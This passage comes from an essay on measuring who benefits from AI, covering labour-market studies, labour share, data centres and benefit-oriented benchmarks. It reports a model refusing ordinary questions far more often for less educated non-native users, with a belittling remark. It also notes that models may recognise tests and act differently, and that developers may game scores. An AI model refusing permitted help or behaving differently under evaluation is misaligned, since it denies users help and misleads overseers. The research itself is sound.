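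These totals are the nearest thing to a direct measure of benefit to users, but they don't show how that benefit is distributed. Suppose that of ten users, four would want $20 to give up a chatbot for a month, four would want $60 and two would want $400. The average is $112, although eight of the ten would accept $60 or less, and the two who want $400 account for 71% of the total value. Like other measures of value in money, these totals also give more weight to richer people, who can afford to refuse larger offers.

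A product can produce a large surplus even if it leaves its users worse off as a group. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that students wanted $59 on average to leave the video app TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. AI assistants that write cover letters could work the same way. An applicant might demand a lot of money to give up her assistant because her rivals have one, although if nobody had one, they would all save the subscription fee and have the same chances.

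### Young workers in exposed jobs

The surplus estimates leave out people who lose work because others use AI. Economists have studied young workers most closely, because AI is good at entry-level tasks such as drafting documents and writing simple code.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records of millions of workers from ADP, a US payroll company. They sorted occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. In the first version of their paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

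This method compares occupations within a firm. If a company goes from 100 young programmers to 88 while its young maintenance staff go from 100 to 101, the estimated effect is a loss of 13 programmers. A fall in the company's sales cannot easily explain this result, because it would affect both groups. But anything else that affected only programmers would also count as an effect of AI. For instance, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and rising interest rates made further expansion more expensive.

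Remote work is another possible cause. Leigh cites research suggesting that it explains most of the slowdown in young people's hiring in the United States, because new recruits are harder to train and supervise from a distance. Jobs that people can do from home mostly involve working at a computer, which also makes them more exposed to AI. Comparing more and less exposed occupations therefore may not separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

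In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found much smaller effects in Denmark. They combined surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces with official records of the workers' pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, and could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%. According to Leigh, they also found that employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, but that firms adopting chatbots were not driving the fall.

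The Danish and American studies measure different things, so both could be correct. Suppose every accounting firm in a town hires 10% fewer graduates because small businesses have started using AI to do their own books, and half the firms use AI themselves. An American-style comparison between accountants and workers less exposed to AI would show a 10% fall, while a Danish-style comparison between firms that use AI and firms that don't would show no difference, because both cut hiring equally. If interest rates had caused the fall instead, each method would give the same result as before, but only the Danish one would be right about AI's effect.

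Leigh also cites an Australian government report, which found that entry-level employment had mostly held up. That makes a collapse in junior hiring unlikely in Australia, but hiring might have grown faster without AI. Countries also differ in how easily firms can cut staff and how quickly they adopt new tools.

The American payroll data are good evidence that young people in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than other workers, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. The Danish results suggest that employers' use of AI was not the main cause in Denmark. Both studies mostly cover a period before AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, became common at work.

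More recently, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, agents that staff worked with directly were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, think the company's experience may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. But Anthropic is unusual because it makes the agents and is growing fast. A smaller share of a growing total can still mean more junior hires, and a young company may want more experienced staff for other reasons as it expands.

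### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US labour market, looked beyond young workers. According to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

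The people affected are hard to find in any other data. A graduate who would have got an office job in 2026 if hiring had continued as before does not appear in a company's redundancy figures, and she may not know whether AI played a part. If AI is the cause, she is a non-user with a negative B_i, like the job applicant who lost interviews to rivals with better letters.

The report can show that white-collar hiring has been weak, but not how much of the weakness is due to AI, which it describes only as a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate, and a different starting year would give a different number. April 2023 came five months after ChatGPT's release, but it also followed a year of sharp interest rate increases. When borrowing is expensive, employers often stop hiring before they lay anyone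 off, so higher rates could also explain the shortage of new hires. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know which employers adopted AI and when, as Humlum and Vestergaard did.

### What goes to owners

National accounts show how income is split between employees and everyone else. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total that people and businesses earn from production. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share was below half.

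Labour's share of income can fall while workers become better off. If total income grows from $100 to $110 and pay grows from $50 to $54, workers have 8% more money but their share drops from 50% to 49.1%. The rest of income includes profit, but also taxes, the earnings of self-employed people and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which rises as companies fill data centres with chips that soon become outdated. Labour's share had been declining for decades before chatbots existed, so the record low is weak evidence about AI in particular.

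There are still reasons to expect AI to favour owners. When AI takes over a task, the money that paid a worker can go to the owners of the software and machines instead. Leigh describes a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation also raises the return on all wealth. A household that invests $1 million for 20 years ends up with about $2.7 million at 5% a year and about $3.2 million at 6%, while a household with no savings gains nothing from the higher rate. Inequality could therefore rise even if AI narrowed the pay gap between junior and senior workers.

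Leigh adds that a few AI companies could become "toll roads across the economy", charging every bank, law firm and shop that depends on them. In 2024, however, users seem to have received many times what providers earned, according to estimates of consumer surplus. Providers were competing for customers at the time, often by giving their products away, and could raise prices once customers found it hard to leave. The data so far neither confirm Leigh's forecast nor rule it out.

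Economists at Anthropic have tried to work out how the split of AI's gains might change by 2030. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise if AI at most roughly doubles the normal rate of economic growth. If growth is faster than any in history, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* notes that more income also shifts from labour to capital. These results depend on assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, so they are not evidence of what has happened.

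Some of the losses may occur in other countries. Leigh warns that cheap AI threatens service exports from India and the Philippines. If the American company in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study eventually needs fewer support agents, its owners and customers could gain while agents in the Philippines lose their jobs.

### People near data centres

Data centres can also burden people who live nearby. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

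On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), the industry lost almost all of them. The votes are real decisions, so they are better evidence of local opposition than a poll. But they don't measure the cost to each household, and some voters may have objected to AI in general. Measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where opposition is already strong.

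A better estimate would compare bills, water supplies and air quality in towns that got a data centre with those in similar towns that did not. It would also have to count local benefits, such as construction work and tax revenue. If a data centre added $10 a month to each household's electricity bill, a retired couple who never used AI would lose $120 a year, unless lower taxes or better services made up for it. A programmer next door would pay the same $120 but might gain far more from using the AI models that run in the data centre.

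### What tests of a model's output would miss

A household earning $200,000 a year and one earning $20,000 can use the same free chatbot, with the same fairness and toxicity scores. Suppose each household that uses it gains $50 a month. At the usage rates in the Census Bureau's household survey, 77% in the top income group and 42% in the bottom one, the average gain across all households would be $38.50 in the top group and $21 in the bottom. The difference comes entirely from the share of households that use the chatbot, so no test of its answers could reveal it.

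A group's average benefit from an AI system is u × G + (1 − u) × N, where u is the share of the group that uses the system, G is the average gain to a user, and N is the effect on everyone else. Adoption surveys estimate u. Choice experiments give a rough estimate of G, based on what people would accept to give the system up. Payroll records and electricity bills contain information about N. Testers cannot learn any of these three values from a model's outputs alone. Researchers know least about N, because they have not yet separated the effects of AI on hiring from those of interest rates and remote work.

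## Whether benchmarks can be extended to measure benefit

A trial of a cover-letter assistant can take months, and by the time it ends the developer may have replaced the model. By contrast, developers can run benchmarks on every new version and fix or drop that version before anyone uses it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that benchmarks cannot show AI's long-term effects on people. But they credit benchmarking with "groundbreaking improvements" in the technology, and note that organisations rely on the results when they design, buy and oversee AI systems.

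Benchmarks also let testers find out how a model answers a suicidal teenager without putting a teenager at risk. For little extra cost, testers can ask the same question while posing as 18 different users, whereas a trial needs far more participants to measure a difference between groups.

If a benchmark tracked benefit, developers who optimised for it would also be improving people's lives. That would be its greatest strength, although critics often complain that developers optimise for benchmarks. Income data can't guide developers in this way because it arrives late and reflects everything else in the economy. Researchers have tried to bring benchmarks closer to measuring benefit by varying the user's apparent identity, testing for behaviour that experts consider good or bad for people, and asking models to allocate resources.

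### Changing who seems to be asking

HELM's fairness tests mostly change the dialect, names or gendered terms in a question. Newer tests keep the question the same and change the information the model receives about the user. They measure what OpenAI calls "first-person fairness", which is fairness to the user rather than to people the text describes.

ChatGPT may know a user's name, so OpenAI compared its responses to users whose names suggested different genders and races. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* studied six models on 66 tasks and detected subtle but systematic differences. The study was mainly in English and covered two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI still uses a first-person fairness test, which appears in its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6. However, a name is a weak indicator of a user's income or education, which matter a great deal for who benefits.

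Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models answer less accurately for users with less education. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The differences on the science questions were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

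Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When the biography described a different user, it answered such questions correctly.

This study comes closer to measuring benefit than HELM's fairness score does, because it compares groups of users. A person whom a model refuses on one question in nine will usually get less help than a person it refuses on one in 28. But people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot with a biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that the biographies they used, many written by a language model, may have exaggerated the results. Someone with little English would also word the question differently, which could widen or narrow the gap. The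 models are now very old, and the study did not measure effects on real users.

Later work suggests that developers can reduce such gaps once they can measure them. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) gave models 18 user identities and measured how far performance for each identity strayed from the average. For Llama 3.3 on the misconception questions, this measure fell from 0.894 to 0.729 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, and to 0.148 with the researchers' method. Making answers worse for the identities that get the best ones would also lower this measure, so a developer would need to check average accuracy too.

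In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested left out more of the useful items when it had a profile of the user or retrieved memories of earlier conversations. When users asked for advice, the chance of an omission varied with their gender, age and physical health. A job seeker whose profile mentions a bad back might never hear about a supervisor's job that she could do well. She would be unlikely to notice the omission, so a survey of user satisfaction would miss it.

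But testers can't treat every difference as a fault, because people need different things. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared answers written with and without a profile of the user. An evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time, but only 54.8% of the time after seeing the profile. Most of that change disappeared when the researchers scrambled the profile, so the evaluator was responding to how well the answer suited the user. An evaluator who doesn't know the user can therefore mistake useful adaptation for poor quality.

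Identity tests can indicate how well a model would serve different users who asked the same question, but they don't measure who uses the model, what alternatives people have, or how it affects people who don't use it.

### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests for behaviour that experts and earlier research associate with good or bad effects on people. Its 809 metrics come from 26 benchmarks, some of which outside experts submitted through an open call. A model passes 460 of the metrics by doing something desirable, such as encouraging a student to reason for herself, and the other 349 by avoiding something harmful, such as discouraging a lonely user from seeing friends.

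A language model drafted the metrics from the source material, and experts reviewed them. For each metric, another model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user in a conversation of up to six turns, often pressing the model under test to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Luna read the conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

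The models passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour, and they differed much more on the harm tests. GPT-5.6 Terra, the best model, passed 75.1% of the desirable-behaviour tests and 68.4% of the harm tests, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, the worst, passed 59.2% and 29.8%. A buyer who compared these two models only on desirable behaviour would miss most of the difference between them.

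Learning was the weakest area, with pass rates of 45.9% for desirable behaviour and 16.3% for avoiding harm. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for her ideas, then wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". This kind of help could plausibly lower students' grades, as an AI tutor did in the trial at a US university. A developer who saw the test result could change the model before any student used it.

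The scores depend on contested judgements about what is good for people. Several metrics count doing the user's work for her as a failure. That makes sense for a student, but a job seeker may just want a good letter. In the Argentine experiment, less educated people gained most from an assistant whose draft they could send to their boss. A model that coached them instead might have scored better on these metrics but helped them less.

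The choice of weights can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.6 Luna beat Claude Sonnet 5 at avoiding harm by 66.3% to 63.6% when every conversation had equal weight, but lost by 58.5% to 59.3% when every benchmark had equal weight. Models with high scores elsewhere tended to do worse on the desirable behaviours in the financial benchmark.

*ImpactBench* includes more checks than most benchmarks. On four metrics that several outside experts rated, the automated judge agreed with the majority 83.3% of the time. But any two experts agreed on only 44% to 73% of conversations, depending on the metric. The experts also assessed whether the example conversations tested a metric properly. Of their 33 assessments, 20 were yes, ten were unsure and three were no. The judge was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second, just behind another OpenAI model. That ranking may be correct,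 but having another company's model judge the same conversations would help check it.

The only user groups compared are teenagers and adults, so the results don't show differences by income or education. Models offered teenagers small steps to try on their own 26.7 percentage points less often than they offered them to adults, but with three scenarios and ten models, that difference is only eight conversations out of 30. None of the simulated conversations involves a competing job applicant or a worker whose employer has stopped hiring.

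The researchers describe the scores as "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes". They warn that the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures. It would take a study of real students to find out whether those who use a high-scoring model learn more.

### Models that share out resources

The Social Welfare Function benchmark is explicitly about distribution. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 language models to distribute tasks, representing job opportunities, among 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks were mathematics problems and factual questions. Giving most of the work to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the money, but left the others with little to do.

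Efficiency was the return on investment, the number of successful tasks divided by their cost. Fairness depended on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that economists usually apply to income:

Gini = Σ_j Σ_k |x_j − x_k| / (2n²x̄)

Here x_j is the number of tasks that recipient j gets, n is the number of recipients and x̄ is the average number of tasks. The formula adds up the differences between all pairs of recipients and scales the total so that the result runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to nearly 1, when one member of a large group gets everything. With 12 tasks and four recipients:

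| Tasks for each recipient | Gini |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |

In the middle row, the differences add up to 32, counting each pair twice, and 32 / (2 × 16 × 3) is 0.33. The coefficient would be the same if the recipients swapped amounts, so it doesn't show who got the most.

The final score is (1 − Gini) × return. An equal allocation with a return of 40 scores 40, and so does an allocation with a Gini of one-third and a return of 60. This formula is a social welfare function, and another such function could rank the models differently.

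DeepSeek-V3 came first with a score of 30.1, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting came last with 18.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first on a popular chat leaderboard, came nineteenth. Shi and colleagues conclude that skill in conversation does not reliably predict skill in allocation, and that most models' allocations favour total output over equality.

Two very simple rules scored higher than all 20 models. Always choosing the recipient with the fewest tasks so far scored 36.5. Favouring the recipients with the best returns scored 31.2, although this rule's allocations were far more unequal than any model's. Even choosing recipients at random beat 15 of the models. Since opposite ideas of fairness can both produce a high score, we can learn little from one about the values behind a model's choices.

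Those choices were also unstable. Threats and offers of rewards made models allocate more equally, while limiting the length of their output made their allocations less equal. If an employment office used a model to assign training places, a change to the model's instructions could change who got one.

Still, the benchmark measures how a model behaves as an allocator, not who gains when people use it. The recipients are programs, which can't be better or worse off, and a task counts as a gain for a recipient even if the task fails. A model could score perfectly on this benchmark and still widen the gap between applicants who can afford a cover-letter assistant and those who can't.

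### From a concept to a measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that measuring AI's capabilities, behaviour and effects is a social science problem. Political scientists can't observe democracy directly, for example, so they define it, decide what evidence would reveal it and then design a way to collect that evidence. Wallach and colleagues adapt this practice into four levels. For the employment office, they might look like this:

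- **Background concept:** the assistant leaves job seekers better off.
- **Systematized concept:** access raises a client's chance of having a paid job six months later, with separate results for clients with and without a degree.
- **Instrument:** a lottery for access, followed by a survey.
- **Measurement:** a rise of, say, 4 percentage points for graduates and 1 point for everyone else.

At the second level, people can argue about what benefit means before anyone collects data. Clients don't need to know anything about software to object that a bad job shouldn't count, or that the office should include people who lose interviews to its clients.

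Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks supports this view. According to *ImpactBench*, 21.7% of the benchmarks in that review didn't define what they were supposed to measure.

Defenders of current tests told Wallach and colleagues that the tests "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. That defence is reasonable for a test that helps engineers find faults, but weaker when an office uses the score to decide whom a system will help, because nobody has to show that the score is related to that outcome.

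Even after researchers define what a test should measure, it can still measure something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two basic checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give less similar results (discriminant validity). If a model's scores on two mathematics tests are no more alike than its scores on a mathematics test and a history test, at least one of the mathematics tests may be measuring something other than mathematics.

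*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied these checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks with the same automated judge resembled each other more than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept. The result held when the researchers replaced the judge on four benchmarks. In *ImpactBench*, one model judges all 809 metrics, so some of the agreement between the scores for learning, health and relationships could come from that model's biases.

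Even good results on these checks would not show that a score measures benefit. Tests could agree closely with one another and still be unrelated to whether users get jobs. Predictive validity, the ability to forecast something outside the test, is more relevant here. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the two kinds of evidence conflicted for economic benchmarks, where tests of how scores fit together disagreed with tests of what the scores predict.

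### How a score could become a proxy for benefit

Medicine has a similar problem. A drug trial that waits for patients to have strokes can take many years, so researchers often measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure. Blood pressure is a good surrogate because many trials have shown that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes.

A plausible surrogate can also fail. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. In a large trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking two of the drugs died more often than those taking a placebo, even though the drugs improved the surrogate by suppressing irregular heartbeats.

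To validate a benchmark in the same way, researchers would run trials with several models that have different scores. They would estimate each model's treatment effect in each group, then test whether differences in score predict differences in effect:

Difference in effect for group g = b_g × difference in score + error

The number b_g is how much the effect on group g changes for each extra point of score. The best test would be to predict a new model's effect from its score alone, then run a trial to check the prediction.

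Invented results for a cover-letter assistant show why each group needs its own estimate. The effects are changes in the percentage of applicants who find work, and the two groups are equally large:

| Model | Benchmark score | Experienced applicants | Inexperienced applicants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| B | 70 | +4 | +1 | +2.5 |
| C | 80 | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| D | 90 | +8 | −1 | +3.5 |

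The score predicts the average effect well, so a researcher who checked only the average would approve it as a proxy. An office that then chose model D for its high score would harm its inexperienced clients, who would do better with model A or B.

A few studies have done parts of this. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had programmers work with several models of varying ability. Models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive, but the gains were not proportional to the scores. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators access to 13 models trained with different amounts of computing power. Translators finished about 12% faster for each tenfold increase in computing power, and less skilled translators gained about four times as much as more skilled ones. The study used computing power rather than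 benchmark scores, but its design is close to what validation needs because it covers many models and compares gains by skill level.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in medicine in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do with the models. This is a reason for caution about *ImpactBench*, which also relies on simulated users. Its researchers have compared the automated judge with human experts, but have not yet compared the scores with outcomes for real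 users.

Validation would be expensive. An office with 400 clients can estimate a model's effect on employment to within about 10 percentage points. Estimating the difference between two models to within 2 points would take 25 times as many people, or about 10,000, and estimating it for each group would take even more. Researchers could save money by measuring interviews instead of jobs, but they would then have to show that extra interviews lead to extra jobs. Model providers could pay for such trials, which would fit Raman and colleagues' proposal that providers study how their development choices affect fairness. If a score passed validation, developers could use it to screen many later models at little cost.

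### Why a validated score might stop working

A score that predicts benefit in one setting may not predict it in another, and the relationship can change as more people use AI. For example, a score for writing quality might predict interviews while only a few applicants have an AI assistant. Once nearly everyone has one, recruiters may stop paying attention to cover letters, and better writing would then no longer help anyone get an interview.

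Because different products built on the same model share its score, validation can only ever apply to a particular kind of use.

The other danger is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose students learn more from models that ask them questions, and a benchmark rewards this. A developer could train a model to end every answer with a question. Its score would rise, but students who had already read the full answer would learn no more than before. *ImpactBench* suggests that developers could use the failures it finds to train models, which could improve them but would also risk weakening the link between score and benefit. The paper also warns that models may recognise that they are being tested, in which case their behaviour could be a poor guide to how they treat real users.

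Some evidence suggests that gaming and selective reporting are not overwhelming problems for tests of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported with their abilities on other benchmarks. If companies had been doing either, models should have looked better on the first set, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, a real difference may have been too small to detect, and it is harder to fake writing a correct program than to fake being supportive.

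Benchmark designers can make gaming harder by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often. They would also need to run new trials from time to time, using models trained after developers began to optimise for the score, to check that the score still predicted how the models affect each group.
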